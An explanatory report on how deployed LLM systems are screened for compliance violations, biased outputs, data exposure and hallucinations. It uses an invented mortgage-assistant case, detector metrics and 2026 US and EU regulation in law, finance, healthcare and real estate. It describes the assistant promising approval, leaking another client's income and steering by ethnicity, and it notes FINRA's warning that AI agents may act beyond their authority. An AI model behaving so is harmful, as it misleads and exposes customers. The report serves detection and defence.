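# Detecting compliance violations, biased outputs, sensitive data exposure and hallucinations in deployed LLM systems

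## The four kinds of failure and how detection is measured

Large language models (LLMs) generate text by predicting likely next words from patterns in their training data. Businesses use them to answer customers, draft documents and support decisions. Detecting LLM failures means deciding whether an answer or action breaks a rule, exposes restricted information, treats groups of people unequally or states something false, preferably before anyone relies on it. Software called a screening layer, which vendors usually call guardrails, checks requests, retrieved material, answers and actions, and can stop or change them. Each check in this layer targets one kind of failure and is called a detector.

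This invented exchange contains all four failures. A customer tells a mortgage broker's online assistant her income and savings, mentions that her parents came from Mexico, and asks whether she could borrow $300,000 and where she might look for a house. The assistant replies that her approval is guaranteed and recommends the Eastfield neighbourhood. It adds that another client, Daniel Webb, got a similar loan on an income of $84,000, and that she should apply through the federal Hearthside Loan, which it says waives the deposit for first-time buyers. The Hearthside Loan does not exist, and the assistant would have recommended a different neighbourhood if she had not mentioned her parents.

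### What went wrong in the reply

The promise of guaranteed approval is a compliance violation, which is an answer or action that breaks a law, a regulator's rule or the deploying company's policy. *Mortgage Acts and Practices—Advertising (Regulation N)* (2012), a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), forbids material misrepresentations in home loan advertising, including false claims that a consumer already has preapproval or a guarantee.

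Webb's income is sensitive data, meaning personal, medical, financial or confidential business information whose disclosure is restricted. The assistant exposed it by giving it to someone with no right to see it.

The Hearthside Loan is a hallucination, meaning a statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. Researchers categorize hallucinations in competing ways. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, uses "confabulation" instead and notes an objection that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software. It explains that a model that predicts likely next words can produce accurate and inaccurate sentences by the same process, and can attach invented reasoning or citations to either.

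The Eastfield recommendation is a biased output. It depends on the customer's ethnicity, when only her budget and her wishes should have counted.

One sentence can fit more than one of these labels. Suppose the assistant had also written that the broker charges no fees, when he does. The statement is false, so it is a hallucination, and Regulation N expressly covers false claims that a loan carries no fees, so it is also a compliance violation. The Hearthside Loan is both as well, because the regulation also covers false claims of a link to a government programme. Quoting Webb's income may break a privacy rule, the CFPB's *Limits on disclosure of nonpublic personal information to nonaffiliated third parties*, which generally requires a financial firm to give notice and a chance to opt out before passing such information to an outsider. As for Eastfield, *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair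 Housing Act*, from the US housing department (HUD), defines unlawful steering to include restricting a buyer's choices because of race or national origin in a way that tends to perpetuate segregation.

Compliance violations overlap with the other three kinds of failure because laws already forbid many false statements, data leaks and acts of discrimination. The overlap is partial. An assistant that gives the wrong opening hours has hallucinated but probably hasn't broken any law. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the monitoring of AI systems into six categories, including compliance, and acknowledges that the borders between them are ambiguous. A company that counts incidents by type has to decide whether to count the Hearthside Loan once or twice.

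### The evidence each judgement needs

The overlap between labels matters more because no single check can determine which labels apply. Each judgement draws on different evidence, most of which lies outside the reply.

If the broker's own policy bans the words "guaranteed approval" outright, a detector can judge the promise of approval from the rule and the reply alone. Regulation N is harder to apply because it forbids misrepresentation, so the detector would also need information on whether a lender had approved the loan.

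Sending Webb's income to Webb himself is routine, but sending it to a stranger, who is not a permitted recipient, is a breach. Software that searches for income figures will find both messages. A detector would also need the client records to check that Webb exists, because if the assistant made him up, the sentence is a hallucination and exposes nobody's data. Some confidential material does not look confidential. An unreleased product's code name, for instance, may be an ordinary English word. *SafeGPT* (2026), a paper on preventing leaks from company LLMs, notes that generic moderation services miss data specific to one enterprise.

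To check the Hearthside Loan, the detector needs a source or an outside fact, such as the broker's product list or a register of federal programmes, because an invented programme with a plausible name and terms reads like a real one.

The Eastfield recommendation differs from the other cases because it is unobjectionable when read alone, and many customers may get it for good reasons. Only a comparison with other people's answers exposes the fault. The standard method is a paired test, which compares the results for two cases that differ only in a group characteristic or a stand-in for one. Fair housing investigators have long done this with human testers posing as buyers.

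Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, adapted the method to seven LLMs and four US cities. They asked each model to recommend five zip codes to a homebuyer, varied the buyer's stated race or ethnicity, and ran every combination of identity, prompt, city and preference 20 times. Even when the prompt gave only the buyer's identity, some models shifted their recommendations towards areas where more of the buyer's own group lived. Adding a lifestyle preference typically increased the number of models that did so. In Chicago, given the same description of a family's needs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black buyers to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side and other buyers mainly to the North Side. A reviewer reading any one of those answers would have had little reason to object to it. These models are now old, and the pattern varied a lot by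 city, sometimes reversing in Houston.

NIST points out that when the suspected harm is a disparity between groups, people can disagree about the right baseline, such as whether the assistant should have sent both customers to Eastfield or neither. *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that HUD has told real estate professionals that sharing crime or school information without discriminatory intent does not violate the Fair Housing Act. A paired test can show that an answer changed with ethnicity, but it cannot show intent, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a language model.

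Products sold as all-in-one tend to cover less than the name suggests. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a "unified" platform that protects against harmful content, attempts to manipulate the model, and data leakage. Those categories might cover Webb's income, but they don't cover the Hearthside Loan or Eastfield.

Many detectors are LLM judges, which are language models instructed to decide whether a text breaks a stated rule or contains a stated fault. Companies use them because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale (*Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026). *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built for the bank Capital One that reads a text alongside a list of policies and returns "violation" or "compliance" for each. The company supplies these runtime policies in plain text when the detector runs, so a compliance officer can change a rule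 by rewriting a sentence. A judge like this is well suited to catching "guaranteed approval", but it has no sound basis for judging the rest of the reply without the client records, the product list and other customers' answers.

### The model and the system around it

The broker's assistant is a deployed system built around a language model, a trained program that turns text into more text. The system also includes the broker's instructions, documents fetched for each question, tools such as a search of client files, and logs of what happened.

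Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and giving them to the model as the basis for its answer. A RAG assistant would search the broker's product sheets for passages about first-time buyers and write its reply from them. A statement is grounded if those passages support it, although it can still be wrong if the sheet is out of date.

This matters for detection because a fault in the reply may have started elsewhere in the system. Webb's income most likely came from the client-file search, which returned a record that this customer's session should never have reached. Models can also leak personal details memorised in training, as NIST notes, but that is unlikely for a local broker's client. A check on the outgoing text might catch the figure, but the permissions on the search would still need fixing. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) argues that guardrails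 concentrate on validating inputs and generated responses and do little to govern authorisation, business approvals or auditability. The false promise could have come from a line of sales copy that someone pasted into the assistant's instructions.

A model's scores in isolation are therefore limited evidence about a deployment, and they also vary by subject. *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on machine-written questions from six fields and used an automated auditor to mark the harmful answers. With non-hostile users, the average risk score was 28.2 out of 100 for law and 9.0 for encyclopedic knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 27.5 and 7.0. The absolute figures deserve little weight because the models are dated and the scenarios were built around known hazards. The gap between fields is more credible because it appeared for every model tested.

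Evaluation before release also differs from screening during use. Before release, testers can repeatedly run prepared cases with known answers. For example, they can send the customer's message a thousand times with the remark about Mexico and a thousand times without it. A screening layer in live use must judge a single reply without an answer key while the customer waits. Bias is the hardest of the four failures to detect this way, because the screening layer can't see how the assistant would have replied to the same message without the remark.

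Testing in advance has limits. Rao and colleagues point out that it happens mostly in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input each time. The system can also change after the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of LLM judges, warns that models hosted by outside providers change as they are updated, sometimes without notice. This applies to both the broker's assistant and any LLM judge checking it.

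### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies in a month. Human reviewers later read all of them and find that 100 contain a compliance violation. The detector's record looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable reply | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are real failures (here 100 of 10,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real failures (90 of 288, or about 31%).

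So a detector that wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable replies still produces more than two false alarms for every violation it catches. Both figures are based on the same 198 false alarms. Acceptable replies outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so 2% of the acceptable replies is more than 90% of the violations. Plain accuracy hides this problem, because software that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these replies.

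F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The broker's detector has an F1 score of about 0.46. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall cannot make up for poor precision.

F1 also depends on the base rate. If the same detector, with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, is tested on 5,000 violations and 5,000 acceptable replies, it flags 4,500 violations and 100 acceptable replies. Precision rises to about 98% and F1 to 0.94, though the detector hasn't changed. Kazemi Rad and colleagues report an F1 of 88.2% for AdaGuard on policies absent from its training. A mortgage broker could expect that figure only if violations were about as common in his traffic as in their test set, and if AdaGuard handled mortgage rules as well as it handled the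 public safety datasets used in the test.

Most of these numbers also depend on the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a reply. If the broker raises the threshold, the detector might flag 120 replies, of which 70 are real violations. Precision rises to 58%, but recall falls to 70%, and the detector misses 30 violations instead of 10. F1 improves to 0.64, but whether the broker is better off depends on what a missed violation costs him.

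A detection score also depends on whether it counts whole examples or individual faults. Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored whole examples because many of the rival systems output one overall verdict instead of one per policy. Under that scoring, a detector that flagged "guaranteed approval" in the broker's reply but missed the other three faults would get full marks for that reply.

Finally, the table is accurate only if the reviewers identified violations correctly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On the PandaLM dataset, the best judge reached 0.753 against a human ceiling of 0.920. On another dataset, the humans reached only 0.562 and the best judge 0.620. If the broker's reviewers disagreed that often, a second team could find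 a different 100 violations in the same 10,000 replies, which would change the detector's recall.

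## Why legal, financial, healthcare and real estate uses are evaluated first

Companies that cannot test every use of an LLM at once usually start with regulated sectors, though the choice of sectors varies. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, began its project on safety priorities with finance, healthcare, education and law. It did not include real estate, although an assistant that picks neighbourhoods by ethnicity can violate the US Fair Housing Act of 1968.

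The argument for starting with regulated sectors has five steps:

1. A firm's existing legal duties apply whatever tool it uses.
2. Errors can cost a customer money, health, a home or a legal right.
3. The firm holds confidential data.
4. Written rules say what counts as a failure.
5. The firm may have to show its records to a regulator or a court.

If all five steps hold, failures in these sectors do the most damage and are the easiest for a tester to recognise. Some of the steps are much stronger than others.

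### How well each step holds

A firm's existing legal duties still apply when it uses AI. According to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, treats its rules as technology-neutral, so a broker who uses generative AI remains responsible for complying with them. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal took a similar position in a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

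But air travel is not one of the usual priority sectors, and the passenger won under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Every business owes duties of some kind, so while those duties explain why a bank can't blame its software, they aren't a reason to test a bank's system before an airline's.

Errors in some legal, financial, healthcare and real estate uses can cause greater losses than errors in other sectors. A wrong answer about a fare costs a passenger a few hundred dollars, whereas a wrong answer about a filing deadline can end a legal claim, and a wrong dose can kill a patient. Regulated sectors have more dangerous uses than most, but they also have many harmless ones, such as writing job advertisements for a law firm or summarising staff meetings at a hospital.

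LLM systems used by law firms, banks and hospitals are tested early partly because they handle confidential records, and exposing those records does harm even when every word is accurate. Confidentiality rules also make testing harder, because a hospital can't simply hand its patients' conversations to an outside evaluator. Testers often have to use invented records instead, and a detector that finds every patient's name in them may do worse on real notes full of abbreviations and misspellings.

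Written rules help testers most when they are specific. Two reviewers will rarely disagree about whether a court citation leads to a real decision or a required disclaimer is present, so a tester can trust the labels used to calculate recall and precision. Rules that depend on words such as "misleading", "competent" or "reasonable" help much less. Rules also change. In June 2026, unintentional discrimination in lending could breach a US federal regulation, but by August, according to the agency that wrote the regulation, it no longer could.

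A firm that deletes its assistant's answers can never work out how many violations its detector missed. The prospect of an inspection encourages firms to keep the records that evaluation needs. This is a weak reason for putting regulated sectors first, since an airline can keep logs too. Logs also create a new risk, because a log of every prompt contains everything clients confided.

### Law

US lawyers must follow state rules of professional conduct, most of which are based on a model published by the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA applied that model to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Under the duty of competence, lawyers must reasonably understand what an AI tool can and can't do, and verify its output to a degree that suits the task. Under the duty of confidentiality, they need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into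 a tool that learns from what users type. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state bars enforce the underlying duties.

The typical failure is a citation to a case that does not exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions in which generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content. The database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. It includes dozens of countries, with the best coverage in the United States, where court information is easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate UK list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

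Charlotin logged 462 cases of hallucinations in court filings in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth. At the third quarter's pace, those 54 days would have produced about 220. The gap may narrow as he finds more decisions, but missing cases are less likely to explain the 19% decline from the first quarter to the third. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and concludes that hallucinations in court filings are not a major problem.

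He may be right about the invented citations that courts catch. The database can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. It also leaves out every error that neither the judge nor the opposing side noticed.

Penalties for the lawyers involved range from modest to severe. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over invented authorities in one brief, and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility but was not fined, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and that the lawyer was fined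 and referred to the bar. An Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

A lawyer's false AI citations can also harm the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

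A Santa Fe defence lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained invented police testimony and invented witnesses. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Catching the invented testimony required comparing the brief with the transcript, because a citation checker only looks up whether cases exist.

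Law probably looks like the worst sector partly because its failures are easy to see. Filings are usually public, a citation takes a minute to look up, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check it. No comparable count exists for client secrets typed into chatbots, because those leaks don't show up in court files. Ranking sectors by documented failures would make the sectors where nobody checks look safer.

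### Finance

Brokerage firms must supervise their staff, keep records, deal fairly with customers and communicate with them in a fair and balanced way. Debevoise lists these four duties as areas where FINRA expects generative AI to raise questions.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, gives two examples of hallucination: misinterpreting a regulatory requirement and misstating a client's information. FINRA asks firms to consider testing for privacy, data integrity, reliability and accuracy. It suggests that after launch they log prompts and answers, review them over time, record which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias.

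Unless a firm records the model version, it can't tell whether 50 false statements in its logs came from the model it still uses or from one its supplier has since replaced.

FINRA's report includes more than unequal treatment of groups in its account of bias. It warns that limited, outdated or skewed training data can lead a model to reflect historical patterns instead of current conditions. An assistant that recommends bonds based on interest rates from five years ago would be biased in this sense, even if it gave every customer the same advice and so passed a paired test for ethnicity.

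FINRA found that member firms use generative AI most often to summarise text and extract information from it, mainly for internal purposes. The common risk is therefore that a colleague relies on a summary that gets a client's details wrong. FINRA also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may disclose sensitive data or act beyond their authority, and that their long chains of steps can be hard to audit.

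Documented penalties in finance have mostly been for something other than errors like a false sentence in a client summary. Debevoise notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department have charged financial firms with "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI does. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, partly over automated lending decisions that risked disadvantaging Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Neither kind of case shows how much a false sentence in a client summary costs a firm. Such errors may be rare, or firms may fix them without telling anyone.

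### Healthcare

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health-privacy law, restricts how healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors use and disclose patient information. Whether it applies depends on who holds the information as well as what the information is. A hospital may breach HIPAA if its assistant reveals a diagnosis to the wrong person, but the Act generally does not cover a person who types the same diagnosis into a consumer chatbot, or the company that runs the chatbot. A detector that analyses only the text can't distinguish these cases.

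Whether medical-device law covers a piece of software depends on its purpose and who uses it. Under a 2016 statute, software that gives recommendations to a clinician can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion does not cover recommendations made directly to patients, so the same model could count as a device when it gives treatment advice to a patient but not when it gives that advice to a doctor. A hospital that wants to rely on the exclusion has to test whether the recommendations are sound and whether the reasons shown to the doctor are accurate and sufficient.

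States have added narrower rules that are easier to check. California passed two in 2024. One requires clinics and hospitals to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person in clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The other allows only a doctor or another licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy. Simple software can check for California's disclaimer, but checking who really made the decision to deny care requires records of what the reviewer saw and how long they spent on it.

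The typical failure is a clinical summary that includes something false or omits something important. The best-documented consequence is a 2024 settlement over a company's claims about how often this happens. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure it advertised.

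If the true rate of severe hallucinations were exactly the advertised one in 100,000, the chance of finding none in n summaries would be (1 − 0.00001)^n, which falls to 5% at about n = 300,000. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that the rate was lower than advertised would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe hallucinations. Finding even one would raise the number needed. A hospital evaluating such a product should ask how many summaries were checked before it asks for the rate.

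### Real estate

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The Eastfield recommendation would violate the Act's ban on steering. US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, which need different tests.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. The broker's assistant does this if it recommends Eastfield because the customer mentioned Mexico.

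Disparate impact means applying a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, calls such practices "facially neutral". A disparity alone does not make a firm liable. The claim fails if the firm has a legitimate business reason for the practice, unless the person suing shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

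Suppose the assistant sends everyone who wants to borrow less than $150,000 to a phone line whose staff rarely call back. If 100 of 1,000 white customers and 250 of 1,000 Black customers want loans that small, the assistant sends 10% of the white customers and 25% of the Black customers to the phone line, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

A paired test would miss this disparity because both customers would ask for $140,000 and both would get the phone number. To find it, the broker has to compare results across all customers, which requires knowing or estimating their ethnicity and recording their outcomes. Audits of mortgage and housing advice, such as the zip code study by Samad and colleagues, mostly look for disparate treatment because a tester can do that without real customers.

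In 2024 the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a class action in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs argued that its scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers. SafeRent used a scoring algorithm, not an LLM, but a landlord's LLM assistant that applied the same criteria in conversation would raise the same question of disparate impact.

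Housing complaint figures can help evaluators choose what to test, though they provide little information about AI itself. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 complaints handled by private fair housing groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance warns against reading the drop as less discrimination, since funding cuts forced some of the groups to close temporarily and most of them to reduce services. The total also leaves out complaints made to HUD, which refused to share its data. More than 55% of the complaints counted concerned disability, so a broker who tests an AI assistant only for racial and ethnic bias would miss the most common kind. For example, the assistant might stop suggesting upstairs flats once a customer mentions a wheelchair, without asking whether the building has a lift.

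### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The argument for evaluating regulated sectors first assumes fairly stable rules, but some of those rules changed in 2026. The biggest US change was to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal ban on discrimination in lending. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the final rule the bureau issued on 22 April removes the regulation's "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 21 July and that it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

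Two other parts of the rule affect what an assistant may write. Regulation B has long prohibited lenders from discouraging people from applying. The amended version focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, and no longer covers statements that merely create a negative impression. An LLM judge could apply the old standard by assessing whether a reply would put an applicant off. The new standard depends on intent, which is hard to identify in a reply that no person wrote. The rule also stops lenders from reserving special credit programmes for applicants of a particular race, colour, national origin or sex. An assistant working from last year's product sheet could give a grounded description of a programme that the lender can no longer offer.

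Opponents of the amended rule have sued twice. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first case on 27 May in Washington, D.C. Both companies' work includes testing lending models for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October. News coverage through November reported no stay or ruling, so the amended rule applies for now.

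Other federal agencies are also pulling back from disparate-impact enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). HUD has proposed eliminating its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act, according to *Reconstructing Opportunity* (NFHA, 2026), a policy paper that urges Congress to reverse the agency's course.

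A mortgage lender with customers in several states has good reason to keep checking for unequal results, although its federal regulator no longer asks it to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives some support for stopping, because it protects lenders who follow the CFPB's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes those rules down. But mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) allows disparate-impact claims. HUD can withdraw its own rules without undoing that decision, and private plaintiffs can still sue. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

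The EU AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess people's credit, but the European Union has delayed when these duties begin. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

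The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which would tell firms how to comply. It also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. European firms that could not lawfully compare results between ethnic groups may now be able to do so, more than a year before the high-risk duties begin.

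### Guidance without obligations

Even bank regulators, who examine firms closely, have so far declined to require any particular testing of LLMs. In April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty quantitative model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

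The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers customer service and credit decisions, among other uses, and in it the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework sets no expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

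State regulators may matter more to most banks. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), they supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI.

No US bank regulator has set a pass mark for detectors, so a bank that reports 90% recall on compliance violations has no official figure to compare it with. The argument from existing duties still holds, because a bank that misleads a customer has broken consumer protection law whether or not anyone issued guidance on chatbots. The argument from written rules is weaker, because those rules define unlawful outcomes but not how much testing is enough.

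### Sector or consequence

The OCC's framework offers a different way to set priorities. The OCC suggests classifying uses by their potential consequences, the amount of agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Morrison Foerster lists further factors from the framework, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are and what the system has permission to do.

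Applying those ideas to a few ordinary uses gives a different order from the one that sector alone suggests:

| Use | In one of the four sectors? | What a failure can cost | Does a person check first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assistant drafts a staff newsletter | Yes | An embarrassing correction | Yes |
| Airline's chatbot explains refunds | No | The price of a ticket | No |
| Hospital's assistant drafts discharge instructions | Yes | A patient takes the wrong medicine | Yes, if the doctor reads closely |
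| Employer's software rejects job applicants | No | A job | Sometimes |
| Landlord's assistant turns away tenants | Yes | A home | No |

A company that prioritized testing by sector would test a bank's newsletter before hiring software, which is hard to defend. The EU's high-risk list avoids this by listing uses within broad areas. It includes uses in employment and education as well as credit assessment, but not a bank's newsletter. The list also has gaps. It covers AI that helps a court research the law but not a law firm's research tool, even though the invented citations in Charlotin's database come from filings submitted to courts.

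Ranking uses by consequence is difficult because it requires knowing what can go wrong, how badly, and who would notice. In the four sectors, decades of court cases and regulation have already supplied much of that knowledge, and there are professionals who can label a test set. It is well established, for example, that steering harms homebuyers. An employer ranking the risks of a new scheduling assistant has much less knowledge to draw on.

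Evaluators also have to weigh the severity of errors together with their volume. If an airline's chatbot handles a million conversations a year and misstates a $200 refund in 1% of them, customers could lose up to $2 million, though no single error is serious. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

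Sector is therefore the better guide for people who build detectors and test sets, because they need clear rules, expert reviewers and customers willing to pay. A firm deciding which of its own systems to test should consider the consequences of an error. Sector doesn't help the mortgage broker decide, because his entire business is regulated. He should start with the replies about loan approval, client records and neighbourhoods, which reach customers without anyone reading them first, and test the marketing drafts later, because he edits those himself.

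## How a screening layer processes a request and its answer

When customers see replies before anyone at the brokerage does, the screening layer has to catch any problems. It works in stages because different evidence becomes available at different times. A typical layer first checks the customer's message, then checks whether the customer is allowed to see each retrieved document. After the model writes an answer, the layer checks the answer and any action the model proposes, then logs the result.

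Products check requests and answers at different points. Microsoft says that Microsoft Foundry, its service for building AI applications, offers four checkpoints: the user's input, a call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard that Microsoft (2026) announced in June, has eight in Microsoft's fuller description, including one for the complete text about to be sent to the model.

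### From the message to the log

An input detector receives the customer's message and returns a category, a severity score or the position of any personal data. In the mortgage example, it would find the customer's income and savings, which she has good reason to give. None of the four failures has happened yet, so this check mainly serves to reject requests the assistant shouldn't handle and to remove data the model doesn't need. *LLM Security & Guardrails*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, gives the example of summarising a court transcript, where software replaces the plaintiff's name with a placeholder before the model reads the text, then restores it in the summary. Replacing the customer's income in the same way would fail, because the answer depends on it.

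The permission check doesn't require judgement about language. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a version in which the application sends a token identifying the user along with the search. The search engine compares the user's identity and group memberships with the list of permitted readers stored with each document, and returns only documents the user is allowed to read. If the lists on the broker's client files had been correct, the search would not have returned Webb's record. The check doesn't test whether a permitted document is accurate, and it relies on the application to pass on the user's identity. Some preview versions before November 2025 returned every document when an application used its own service key and left out the user's token.

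Fetching documents before checking permission is riskier than checking first. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites one study in which filtering after retrieval still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, and others in which filtering inside the database eliminated leaks between customers. A simple fixed filter reached an F1 of 0.93 to 0.94, compared with 0.89 for one that used AI to work out each user's role.

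Document permissions also fail to prevent some leaks. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a rule, applied at every stage of processing, that everyone who receives an output must have the right to see its contents. If the assistant drafts an email to a couple and their estate agent, for example, all three need that right. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a model can infer a sensitive fact from several fragments that are harmless separately.

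The output detectors receive the model's reply, along with whatever else the system passes to them. From the reply alone, they can detect the promise of approval and Webb's name. If they also have the product list, they can detect that the Hearthside Loan isn't on it, but they still can't detect anything wrong with Eastfield. A detector may return a score, a verdict or the faulty words, and the application has to act on that result. For example, when Microsoft's content filter stops a non-streamed answer, the application usually receives no text, only a code showing that the filter stopped it, so the broker's developer has to decide what the customer sees instead.

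If the assistant can also send email, a detector receives the tool's name and the values the model has filled in before each email is sent. In Microsoft's example, a rule checks the recipient's address and blocks any email going outside the company. That would stop an email carrying Webb's record to a stranger, but not one telling a colleague that the Hearthside Loan exists. Searching the client files is also a tool call, so the detector often runs before the model writes its answer, and may run several times.

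Logging is the last step. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing company AI, requires the record of each retrieval to include at least the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision, the sources and their versions, and a reason code. That would let the broker trace Webb's income back to the decision that released it. If the broker also keeps the replies, he can compare the neighbourhoods recommended to different customers.

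### Four families of detector

Any of these stages can use detectors from four families:

| Family | What it needs | Typical delay | Characteristic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
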